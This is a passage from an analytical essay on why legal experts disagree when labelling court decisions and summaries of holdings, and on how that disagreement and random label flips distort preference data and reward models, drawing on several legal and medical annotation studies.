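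Arvin gives an example that comes close to this. The passage is about when a telephone company's customer counts as having ordered a service. In two of the options, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator, does not apply. One explains why, and the other says only that it does not apply "in such circumstances". Four models chose the first, one chose the second, and two chose a different option. The passage gives little reason to choose between the first two, but at most one can be correct.

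Arvin tested eight models on 5,314 questions. When all eight chose the same answer, it was right 92.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 58.0% when they gave two different answers and 17.4% when they gave five. Arvin suggests that the questions that split the models may be more ambiguous or complex, which is plausible, but the fall in accuracy is weak evidence for it because models that give different answers can't all be right. A lawyer looking for errors in the answer key could sensibly start with the 170 or so questions on which all eight models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one, though the models may all have made the same mistake.

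*Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues, 2024) used official headnotes in the same way. Its dataset has about 20,000 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, with headnotes written by the court's judges and clerks. Two lawyers compared 189 generated headnotes with the official ones, on the assumption that the official headnote was ideal and any departure from it should lower the score. They did not read the decisions. Because the lawyers' time was limited, the researchers had them cover more headnotes instead of measuring agreement, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on which lawyer gave them.

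A third lawyer read six of the decisions in full. One concerned the principle that public fees should not exceed the cost of a service. The official headnote left open whether this principle has constitutional status. The third lawyer read one generated headnote as denying that status and another as affirming it, and found support for both in the judgment, though a stricter reader might object that both went further than the court did. The two lawyers in the main evaluation saw only the official headnote, so they could not have known that either version had any support.

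The third lawyer's comments weren't always consistent with the official text. The lawyer criticised one generated headnote for referring to the "principle of causality" instead of the polluter-pays principle, but the official headnote, in English translation, also uses "principle of causality".

Newer datasets still take this approach. *CJEUSumm* (Rataj, Steffes and colleagues) pairs decisions of the EU Court of Justice with the court's official press releases, providing 26,218 reference summaries without anyone choosing between rival statements of a holding.

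### What a model can lose

Suppose a benchmark contains *Dunn* and 99 other cases, each with one official headnote. In 30 of the 100, including *Dunn*, lawyers could defend either a broad or a narrow statement of the holding. Model A states the law correctly in 90 cases, including all 30 of these, but happens to match the official version in only half of the 30. The benchmark counts the other 15 as wrong, so Model A scores 75. Model B states the law correctly in only 80 cases, again including the 30, but it has learned how broadly the court usually writes and matches the official version in all 30, so it scores 80. Model B ranks higher even though it misstated the law in 20 cases and Model A did so in 10.

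The Swiss results include a similar reversal, though its cause is less certain. Rolshoven and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, on official headnotes and compared it with DeepSeek R1, a much larger model that saw only one example. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, the small model scored 28 and DeepSeek R1 scored 21. When a language model rated both on accuracy, completeness, clarity and references, DeepSeek R1 scored 42 and the small model 31. The small model had learned to imitate the court's wording but captured less of the substance of its headnotes. Both measures used the official headnote as the standard, so a model could not earn credit on either for writing a better one.

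The German reviewers could give a generated summary credit for improving on the court's own, and in the second round one of them did. The summary was almost identical to the court's but also cited the relevant statute, which the reviewer considered an improvement. The Swiss lawyers' instructions would have required them to deduct marks for the extra citation.

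## Error, ambiguity and different standards

Two lawyers could disagree about whether the ruling on weekly inspections in *Dunn* is a holding for at least three reasons. One may have misread the opinion and thought that the courier won on that argument, an error the lawyer would correct after rereading the page. Or both may have read the opinion correctly but used different definitions of a holding, each accepted by some courts, so the question has more than one defensible answer. Or they may agree that a ruling must be necessary to the judgment, but one may demand stronger evidence of necessity. That lawyer would label fewer rulings as holdings over a hundred opinions.

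Only the slip is clearly a label error. Researchers can look for signs that help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause | The same person labels again | The annotators review the dispute | Direction of the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label usually changes | Its author withdraws it | Usually no pattern |
| More than one defensible answer | The label may change | Both labels survive | Usually no pattern |
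| Different thresholds | The label usually stays the same | Both labels survive unless someone sets a common threshold | Lopsided |

None of these signs is conclusive. An annotator who finds a question evenly balanced may answer it differently on different days, so a changed label isn't necessarily a mistake. Mistakes can also lean in one direction, because it is easier to overlook a passage than to mark one by accident.

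### Labelling again and reviewing disputes

Medical researchers often have the same person judge the same material twice, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers very rarely report such a check. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024) does report one. Eight third-year law students, working in groups of two or three, marked passages in 200 provisions of EU regulations. Each group looked for different things, such as references to other laws, exceptions, or obligations and rights.

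The students had more than ten rounds of training. After labelling the provisions, they learned where they disagreed, but not what anyone else had marked, and could revise their own labels. One of the researchers then acted as arbiter and corrected the conflicts that remained. The students also labelled 20 of the provisions a second time. The table shows chance-corrected agreement at each stage:

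| Passages marked | First labels | After the students' revision | After the arbiter's revision | Each student with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77, 0.91 |
| Exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.78 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | No prohibitions marked |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62, 1.00, 1.00 |
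| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.05, 0.00, not calculable |

Many of the disputes about exceptions look like slips. One student first marked 38 exceptions, while the other two marked 26 and 23. After the revision, the counts were 39, 37 and 37, so the other two had apparently overlooked some exceptions the first time. But the revision was not completely blind, because a student who had marked nothing in a sentence and was told of a disagreement could work out that someone else had marked something. Some of the added marks may therefore reflect deference rather than corrected mistakes.

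Most disputes about powers and rights remained after the revision. For example, students disagreed about whether "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" imposes an obligation or grants a power. Van Dijck and colleagues accept that their guidelines for these two categories need more work, so a better definition might settle some of these disputes.

The last column is harder to interpret. On obligations, the students agreed less with their own earlier labels than with one another. When marking conditional statements, one student had a kappa of −0.08 with their own earlier labels, but 0.71 and 0.79 with the other two students. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students saw several answers as justified, because students who had misunderstood the task would not have agreed so well with the others.

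Ambiguity alone doesn't explain this pattern. If a question is so balanced that everyone answers at random, people should agree with themselves about as often as with others, not less. The agreement between students was measured on their first pass, so they may have been tired or careless in the second, after 30 to 50 hours of labelling. The sample of 20 provisions is also small. For rights, the students were consistent with themselves but not with one another, which is consistent with different thresholds. But each student marked only one to three rights in those 20 provisions.

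More experienced annotators also kept most of their labels after discussion. In *Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues, 2023), nine Italian law professionals divided 50 judgments on unfair competition into sections such as background, claims, reasoning and decision. They met three times to negotiate the guidelines and could revise their labels. From one saved copy of the data to the next, they kept an average of 96% of their marked passages.

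Agreement was still only moderate, averaging 0.64 for the main sections on a measure of both labels and boundaries (1 is perfect). Judges often announce a decision in the middle of their reasoning, and annotators continued to label those sentences differently even after discussing the problem at length. This suggests slips were not the main cause of disagreement. However, nobody asked the annotators to re-examine particular disputes, and the 96% does not include passages they added later.

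### Missing context in human rights cases

Experts can also disagree because they don't have enough information to answer the question. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in European human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases. One had been a lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights and the other a trainee there. For each article of the human rights convention that an applicant relied on, the experts highlighted the facts that made a violation more or less likely. The researchers published the resulting 76 case-article pairs as the RaVE dataset.

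Kappa, calculated word by word, averaged only 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56. Part of the disagreement arose because one expert highlighted more text than the other, an average of 485 words per pair compared with 373. To look for other causes, the researchers drew up a taxonomy of disagreement. The causes related to the material are ambiguous law, a confusing account of the facts, and missing context. Those related to the annotators are carelessness or software problems, personal judgment, and changes over time in the person's views or in the law.

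The researchers then tested several of these causes using measurable features, and missing context had the largest effect. Applicants often make a main allegation and several subsidiary ones, but the court's database tends to record only the main one. The researchers restored the missing allegations but did not tell the experts which were subsidiary. Kappa averaged 0.09 for the restored allegations and 0.28 for the rest. It was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.15 against 0.26). That article has many parts, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had relied on.

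In these cases, the experts had to guess what the applicant had argued, and more information might have removed disagreements that look like legal ambiguity. Similarly, the students in the EU study saw one provision at a time, so they couldn't check whether a sentence allowing shops to sell existing stock was an exception to a rule elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues call missing context the main source of disagreement, but they could compare it only with the causes they tested. They assumed that careless mistakes were rare and did not have the experts label anything twice. They also ran seven tests on 76 pairs from only 40 cases. The result for restored allegations remains significant after a correction for that many tests, but the result for Article 6 does not. Another finding, that the experts agreed more on the facts when they predicted different outcomes, is unreliable because the paper describes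 the coding of that variable in two incompatible ways.

### Two French experts and an adjudicator

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, published enough detail to estimate how much disagreement came from different thresholds. Three of the researchers, all trained in French civil law, judged whether passages from court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two of them labelled all 1,015 pairs of passage and article:

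| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: yes** | 425 | 83 |
| **First expert: no** | 256 | 251 |

The two experts agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.33. The first answered yes 50% of the time and the second 67%. If both made independent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be 21% under the earlier error formula.

The third expert settled the 339 disputes, answering no to 314 and yes to 25. The published totals imply that the third expert upheld the yes on 9 of the 83 pairs where only the first expert had said yes, and on 16 of the 256 where only the second had. Measured against the final labels, the first expert was right on 925 pairs and the second on 766, which gives error rates of 9% and 25%. A single rate of 21% is therefore too high for the first expert and too low for the second.

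The first expert looks much more accurate, but this may mostly reflect a stricter threshold. The third expert rejected 94% of the second expert's disputed yes answers, but also 89% of the first expert's. This tendency to answer no favoured the first expert, who had said no more often. An adjudicator who answered yes to every disputed pair would have put the second expert ahead, with 92% to the first expert's 75%.

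Different thresholds for saying yes can account for about half of the disagreement. If one person says yes to 508 pairs and another to 681, they must disagree on at least 173, however carefully they read. The other 166 disagreements could come from slips or from questions with more than one defensible answer.

The published examples suggest that some disagreements were mistakes and others were real disputes about the law. In one passage, a party denied having given up the right to rely on a time limit. The first expert read this as the court applying the rule on waiver, but the sentence only reported the party's argument. This is probably a slip that the first expert would withdraw. In another passage, a court treated a copy of a credit offer as only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from the Civil Code. The second expert said that the court had applied the Code's article on proof.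 The other two disagreed because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof. Rereading the passage would not settle that dispute, because it is about the boundary between two bodies of law.

These experts would have agreed much more often on ordinary material. To make the test difficult, Floro and colleagues started with 40,566 possible pairs, kept only the 10% to which OpenAI's o3 model had answered yes, and chose the 1,015 pairs from that group. As a check, the experts also labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, and the first two experts agreed on 98. If the agreement rates in these two samples held for all the candidates, those two experts would have agreed on about 95% of them. The figure is rough because neither sample was random, but as with Hellyer's citations, the choice of items made disagreement look more common.

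The third expert never reviewed the 676 pairs on which the first two agreed. This matters because the third expert was much stricter about the disputed pairs. If the third expert had rejected even a tenth of the 425 pairs that both others accepted, about 43 more final labels would have changed from yes to no.

Floro and colleagues also trained models on the final labels. They argue that the models fail where experts disagree, but this is true only of wrong yes answers. Their best system, a combination of four models, wrongly answered yes to 66 pairs, 45 of which were disputed. Overall, it made mistakes more often on the agreed pairs (182 of 676, or 27%) than on the disputed ones (56 of 339, or 17%). It often answered no when the correct answer was yes, and the experts had agreed on nearly all of those pairs.

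A fairer comparison uses only the pairs with a final label of no. The system wrongly answered yes to 14.3% of the disputed pairs and 8.4% of the agreed ones, so the disputed pairs were harder for it. But one of the two original experts had also answered yes to each of the 45 disputed pairs the system got wrong, and a more lenient adjudicator would have counted many of those answers as correct.

### Was the overruled expert wrong?

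The answer depends partly on an old argument in the philosophy of law. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an "open texture", with a core of clear cases surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that existing law does not dictate an answer in the penumbra, so a judge has to choose one.

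In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases generally have a right answer, which judges have a duty to find. In his view, the right answer follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. He thought it could exist even when good lawyers disagreed about it and nobody could prove it.

Suppose a guest slips on ice in the car park, and two lawyers disagree about whether *Dunn* makes the landlord liable. For Hart, if this case is in the penumbra, neither lawyer is wrong until a court decides it. For Dworkin, one of them is already wrong, but it could be the one most other lawyers agree with. On either view, being in the minority does not make a label an error. More experts and better arguments could bring a dataset closer to the truth if Dworkin is right, but if Hart is right, more labels for a penumbral case would only give a better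 picture of lawyers' opinions.

Many annotation tasks avoid part of this problem because they ask what a court did rather than what the law requires. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon report one study of each kind in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*. When 27 final-year law students recorded what the court had found on particular points, kappa was 0.57. When 41 students, some of them computer scientists, read only the facts and predicted whether the court would find a violation, kappa was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the group. The first group also had more thorough training, so the type of question may explain only part of the difference.

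Asking annotators what a court did does not remove the penumbra completely, because the instructions can also be unclear in some cases. The French experts, for example, had to decide what counts as applying an article implicitly. Floro and colleagues liken their disputed pairs to Hart's penumbra, but say their data don't prove that real ambiguity caused the disputes.

### When judges disagree

Judges' votes are one way to test how often legal questions stay open after careful thought. Judges on the same bench study the same case and discuss it before they vote, so careless mistakes should be rare. For *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) collected the votes of the European Court of Human Rights on 17,604 pairs of case and article. The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs. In about 60% of the splits in seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented. If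 every case had gone to a chamber of seven, two judges chosen at random would have disagreed on about 3% of the pairs.

The 7% is close to the 8% of citations that Hellyer marked as ambiguous, but the two tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. The 7% is also an uncertain guide to how often the law leaves a question open. Many cases are routine, which lowers the figure, and a judge with doubts may join the majority to present a united court. The dissents don't settle the argument between Hart and Dworkin, since Dworkin would say that one side was mistaken.

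The two RaVE experts agreed more on cases where the court had split, with an average kappa of 0.34, than on cases where it had been unanimous, with an average of 0.22. If split votes identify ambiguous cases, the experts should have agreed less on them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had become more settled by the time the experts read the cases. Another explanation is that the experts were marking relevant facts, and people can agree on which facts matter while disagreeing about how much weight they deserve. The averages imply that only about 10 to 16 of the 76 pairs came from split courts, so the result may not hold in a larger sample.

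The split-vote study also examined what made splits more even. Its averages are too high to include unanimous votes, so it seems to have compared only split votes. Judges were slightly more evenly divided in cases against countries that rank high on democracy. The study reports a similar result for vulnerable applicants, with a p-value of 0.006, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.06, which most researchers would not count as significant. Judges were no more evenly divided in what the court calls key cases, which often raise new legal issues. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that social and political context matters more than unsettled law. The evidence is weak, because the court chooses its key cases after deciding them and may prefer those on which the judges largely agreed.

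A language model trained to predict violations had an F1 score of 69 on unanimous votes and 54 on split ones, so split cases were harder for the model too. But among the 112 split pairs in the test, a case's difficulty for the model was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided.

### What adjudication can settle

A court majority's answer is legally binding in that case even if the dissenters had the better argument, whereas an adjudicator on an annotation project can decide only what the dataset will contain. Adjudication is still useful because most training methods need one label per item and a careful senior reader can catch mistakes, such as the misreading of the French party's denial.

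The EU study shows how hard it is to correct only mistakes. The arbiter meant to fix labels that broke the guidelines and leave genuine disagreement alone. But agreement then rose to 0.89 on obligations and 0.98 on prohibitions, and Van Dijck and colleagues doubt that he did only that. They think it more likely that he applied his own interpretation of the guidelines. We therefore can't infer from the higher scores how many of the students' labels were mistakes.

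Adjudication also adds less information than it seems to. When two equally reliable experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their labels cancel out, and the final label is only as reliable as the adjudicator. If all three French experts made independent mistakes 21% of the time, about 71 of the 339 disputed pairs would have the wrong final label. So would about 46 agreed pairs that nobody checked, bringing the total to 12% of the dataset. The error rate on disputed pairs could be higher than 21%, since those pairs are probably harder than average.

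Zanoli and colleagues chose not to use a senior adjudicator because they thought that removing disagreement would hide the nature of the task. But there is no benefit in keeping disagreements caused by slips. It would be better to have an adjudicator who can record that both labels are defensible, and who reviews a mix of disputed and agreed items without being told which are which. A second adjudicator could repeat part of the work to measure agreement on the final labels.

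Few legal datasets contain enough information to check any of this. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how the creators of legal datasets handled disagreement and found that they had removed all traces of it from every dataset in the review. They often published little about how they had reached the final labels. According to Van Dijck and colleagues, the review covered 29 publications, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Disagreement was therefore common enough to matter to anyone using the data.

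Mumford and colleagues published each student's answers, and the Czech project on judicial formalism published each annotator's original labels. In the French study, one of the two original experts had said yes to 314 of the 565 pairs with a final label of no (56%), but the experts had disagreed on only 25 of the 450 pairs with a final label of yes (6%). Someone who saw only the final labels would have no reason to trust the yes labels more than the no labels.

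## How disagreement becomes noise in preference data

A lawyer who labels a preference pair answers a simpler question than most of the annotators described so far. Given the broad and narrow summaries of *Dunn*, the lawyer only has to pick the better one, without stating the holding or even deciding whether either summary is accurate. Two lawyers may make the same choice despite disagreeing about the categories, or choose differently even though they agree that both summaries are accurate. How much this matters depends on the formula that turns choices into scores.

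### Random flips

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the Bradley-Terry model in full. If a reward model gives responses a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that an annotator prefers a is:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), and Δ is the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a is chosen over b, and a gap of 2.20 in a's favor gives 90%. Training fits the scores to the choices, so if lawyers choose a 90% of the time, the gap should settle near 2.20.

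The other 10% of choices are not necessarily mistakes. The model assumes that careful people sometimes choose differently, and that they do so more often when the responses are close in quality. A flip is different: the annotator misses a line or clicks the wrong button, and the dataset records the response they would have judged worse on a careful reading. If this happens to every pair with the same probability ε, the flip rate, then:

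P(the label names a) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(Δ)

With ε = 0.2, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. A reward model that makes no allowance for flips would infer a gap of about 1.05, less than half the true one. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| True preference | True gap | Preference in the data | Inferred gap | Two annotators agree, no flips | Two annotators agree, 20% flips |
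|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 52% | 51% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 | 63% | 55% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 82% | 62% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 98% | 67% |

The better response still gets more than half the labels at any flip rate below 0.5, so the responses stay in the same order. But the largest gaps between them shrink the most. A summary that names the wrong winner might score only slightly below one that is merely clumsy.

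Flips also make each label less informative. With a flip rate of ε, finding the better response in a close pair takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

Experiments are broadly consistent with this. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly corrupted a quarter of their training labels, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) flipped some preference labels for a simulated four-legged robot and found that every method performed worse as the flip rate approached 50%.

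Legal work shows a similar contrast between single and pooled choices. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers made 1,530 choices between pairs of documents for 30 tasks, such as advising a client by email or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in precision, depth and other respects. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level only 66.9% of the time. But when the researchers pooled about 51 choices per task to rank the three levels, the ranking's correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908. A typical preference dataset has only one choice per pair, so a reward model has to average over similar pairs instead.

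### Tastes that annotators share

Averaging can't remove a preference that most annotators share. Suppose the narrow summary of *Dunn* is better by a gap of 0.5, so 62% of choices should favour it. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would reduce that to 57%, but enough labels would still show the narrow summary ahead. Now suppose no labels are flipped, but every annotator likes broad statements enough to shift the gap by 1 towards the broad summary. The narrow summary would then get only 38% of choices. More labels would only make the wrong order look more certain, and the reward model would learn to score breadth as if it were quality.

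Agreement rates would not reveal this shared taste, like other shared mistakes. Two annotators would agree on this pair 53% of the time with or without it, because a 62–38 split produces the same agreement whichever summary gets the 62%.

Length may have had this kind of effect in *JudgmentBench*, where the better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, then had returning lawyers make 300 more choices. The lawyers had originally chosen the better documents more often than chance, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66% of that excess. If that share applied to all the original choices, the lawyers would have picked the better of two equally long documents only about 56% of the time.

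That doesn't prove the lawyers were biased because, as Yang and colleagues point out, good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and details. Their estimate also assumes that being longer helps the better document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Still, the median choice took less than two minutes, and Yang and colleagues accept that some lawyers may have used length as a shortcut. Length would be a worse guide for summaries of holdings, where a longer summary may just include more dicta.

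A shared standard can even produce labels that are wrong more often than right. In tasks with a simulated robot hand, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compared people's choices with the true reward, which the simulator calculates. The choices contradicted it 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Carelessness alone would raise the rate to 50% at most, so the 60%, unless it arose by chance, suggests that people were judging the movements by something other than the official reward. The same check can't be run on summaries of holdings, because no simulator can calculate which summary is better.

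### Hard pairs and close calls

Flip rates also vary from one item to another. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the probability of a wrong label on item x as ρ(x) and show how it enters training. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and its expected value for the item is:

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the true label + ρ(x) × loss against wrong labels

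Training mostly follows the true label when ρ(x) is small, but it mostly pushes the score in the wrong direction when ρ(x) is above one half, even if the rest of the dataset is clean.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of case summaries. In 900 pairs, one summary has an obvious fault, and annotators choose the faulty one only 2% of the time. In the other 100, the more fluent summary leaves out an exception only a specialist would know, and annotators choose the incomplete one 60% of the time. About 78 labels, or 7.8%, are wrong. These errors would do little harm if they were evenly spread, but about 60 of them fall in the 100 pairs where expert labels matter most, so the reward model learns to prefer the incomplete summary in those cases.

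The direction of the error can matter too. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with labels that rate a single response as good or bad, allows a different error rate for each direction. Separate rates are useful in cases like the French civil law study, where most of the second expert's errors were wrong yeses. Measured against the final labels, the expert's overall error rate was 25%, but the expert wrongly said yes to 42% of the pairs whose final label was no and wrongly said no to only 2% of those whose final label was yes.

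Bad labels are hard to find in a dataset with one label per pair. If a lawyer chose the broad summary of *Dunn*, the label could record a slip, a taste for breadth or a close call that might have gone the other way on another day. Even a thousand labels for the same pair would not separate slips from close calls. If 74% of them favour one summary, the true preference could be 90% with a flip rate of 20%, or 74% with no flips. Likewise, the 66.9% in *JudgmentBench* fits an average gap of about 0.70 with no flips, a gap of about 1.28 with 20% flips, or pairs that were all clear-cut with 33% flips.

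Comparing more than two responses can help distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement, but only under strong assumptions. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferences add. If 90% of lawyers prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c, then 98.8% should prefer a to c. If 20% of the labels were flipped, the data would show 74%, 74% and 79%. Without flips, two preferences of 74% would imply a third of 89%, so the shortfall indicates flips. But this works only if every pair has the same flip rate and lawyers judge all the responses on a single scale. A group that weighs accuracy against breadth could produce the same shortfall without making any mistakes.

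Some datasets also ask how much better the preferred response is, which gives more information. Afsharrad and colleagues include ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" in their model and learn from the data how large a gap each one represents. A rating of "slightly better" suggests that the annotator saw a close call. But these ratings don't reveal confident mistakes, and the law students who labelled Supreme Court paragraphs were often confident about labels that another student would have disputed.

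### From categories to pairs

Some disagreement about categories disappears when annotators compare two responses. Suppose two lawyers would both rate a summary 6 out of 10, but one accepts anything above 5 and the other requires a 7. They disagree about whether the summary is acceptable, but both would choose it over one they rate 3. Different thresholds could account for about half the disagreement between the first two French experts, and much of that half might have disappeared if they had compared pairs of responses instead.

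*LEXam* (2025) offers some evidence for this. Three legal experts marked 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. The correlation between two experts' marks averaged 0.70, but their weighted kappa averaged only 0.49. Kappa falls when one marker is consistently stricter than another, but correlation does not. The experts therefore seem to have agreed more about which answers were better than about what mark each deserved. This is not a direct test of preference pairs, however, because the answers were to different questions.

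Annotators who agree on the quality of two good responses can still disagree about which is better. Two lawyers might both consider two summaries accurate, score one 8 and the other 8.1, and then choose between them almost at random. In the Bradley-Terry table above, two annotators who never slip agree on 98% of pairs with a gap of 4.60 but only 52% of pairs with a gap of 0.41. A developer could move the agreement rate across most of that range just by choosing different pairs.

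Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *GDPval*, where professionals in 44 occupations compared AI work with human work without being told which was which. They agreed with one another most when the AI work came from weaker models, because it was easier to tell from the human work and less likely to win. If that is the reason, agreement should fall as models approach the human standard, even if the professionals are just as careful.

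*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors also agree more on clear cases. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, doctors judged whether each answer met particular criteria. They disagreed much less often on answers that nearly always passed than on borderline ones. Part of this result is automatic, because the study measured an answer's quality with the same votes it used to measure disagreement. A smaller effect remained when the study left the case in question out of the quality measure.

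*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested whether disagreement about categories carries over into preference pairs, though with AI models as the judges. Four models labelled 1,139 answers to legal questions. On whether the retrieved documents supported an answer, two judges agreed 84.3% of the time on average. Since 86% of answers were fully supported, that corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.35 to 0.38. Applying the same ranked list of criteria to each judge's labels nevertheless produced largely the same preference pairs. So disagreement about a category need not reach the preference data. But lawyers who choose directly between two answers don't apply a fixed list, so their pairs might be less stable.

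### Estimated noise in public datasets

Pan and colleagues estimated how many labels were wrong in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

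The percentages come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on it and flags labels that the prediction strongly contradicts. They are therefore shares of suspicious labels, not of labels confirmed to be wrong.

The two highest figures are hard to accept as flip rates. If 47.77% of SHP's labels were random flips, identifying the better response in a close pair would take about 500 times as many labels as in clean data, and a reward model could learn almost nothing from the dataset. Many of the flagged labels are more likely to be close calls, especially since SHP infers its preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

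The method may also have created some of the apparent noise. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one response at a time, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in that dataset's training set. They seem to have split each pair and labelled the preferred response good and the other bad. The better of two poor answers would then be labelled good, and Cleanlab might flag that label as an error even though the original choice was correct.

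The low figures may understate label noise. A model trained on a dataset learns its annotators' shared tastes, so it tends to predict the labels those tastes produce and leave them unflagged. If every annotator in a legal dataset preferred longer summaries, Cleanlab would be more likely to flag the few labels that favoured a short one. The 6.09% for UltraFeedback may partly reflect how predictable an AI annotator is.

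### How often professionals agree about AI work

Agreement between professionals is a more direct measure, but many studies have them grade one response at a time, and few have them choose between two. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts in law or finance checked the same AI answers against a list of criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) did the same with doctors in Japan, and *GreekBarBench* (2025) had two Greek lawyers mark bar exam answers. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three annotators instead compared pairs of AI-written legal reasoning for 500 questions.

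| Study | Field | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Law | Choose between two documents | 66.2% with the majority of the other lawyers |
| *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* | Law | Compare two pieces of reasoning | Alpha 0.615 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | Compare AI and human work | 71%, with half credit when one grader calls a tie |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | Check answers against criteria | Kappa 0.589 |
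| *GreekBarBench* | Law | Mark answers from 1 to 10 | Alpha 0.74 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medicine | Check answers against criteria | Doctors split on 22.5% of cases |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Medicine | Check answers against criteria | Balanced F1 0.756 |

These figures use different scales, so they can't be ranked against each other. On Patwardhan and colleagues' measure, graders who chose at random would score 50% if they never called a tie and 56% if they called a tie a third of the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Leaving ties aside, agreement would have fallen below 71% if graders had independently flipped more than about 18% of their choices at random, even if every pair was clear-cut. The graders spent over an hour on an average comparison, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement.

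The lawyers' 66.2% probably understates how much they would agree on the same two documents. Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions at each quality level, so two lawyers comparing "excellent" with "good" on the same task usually read different texts. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* reports that at least two of its three annotators agreed on 96% of questions, but with three possible verdicts (win, tie or loss), random answers would produce such a majority 78% of the time.

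In HealthBench, doctors judged that the answer met the criterion in 77% of their verdicts, so kappa works out at only about 0.37. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in strictness between doctors explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so thresholds seem to matter much less here than for the French lawyers. The criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case in ways the study mostly couldn't explain.

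The study did find that missing information was one cause of disagreement. Doctors split on 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem arose. Similarly, specialists in human rights law disagreed more when they didn't know what the applicant had argued. But in the medical study, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of the rest came from doctors being inconsistent with themselves. It could be a lot, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

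Experts can also agree on a standard without agreeing on how to apply it. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria in *PRBench*, yet two experts who used the criteria to grade answers had a kappa of only 0.589. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split answers into separate points before legal experts judged them, which improved agreement on correctness by 11%, but agreement on relevance stayed low. A choice between two accurate summaries depends largely on relevance, so splitting answers may do little to improve agreement on the closest preference pairs.

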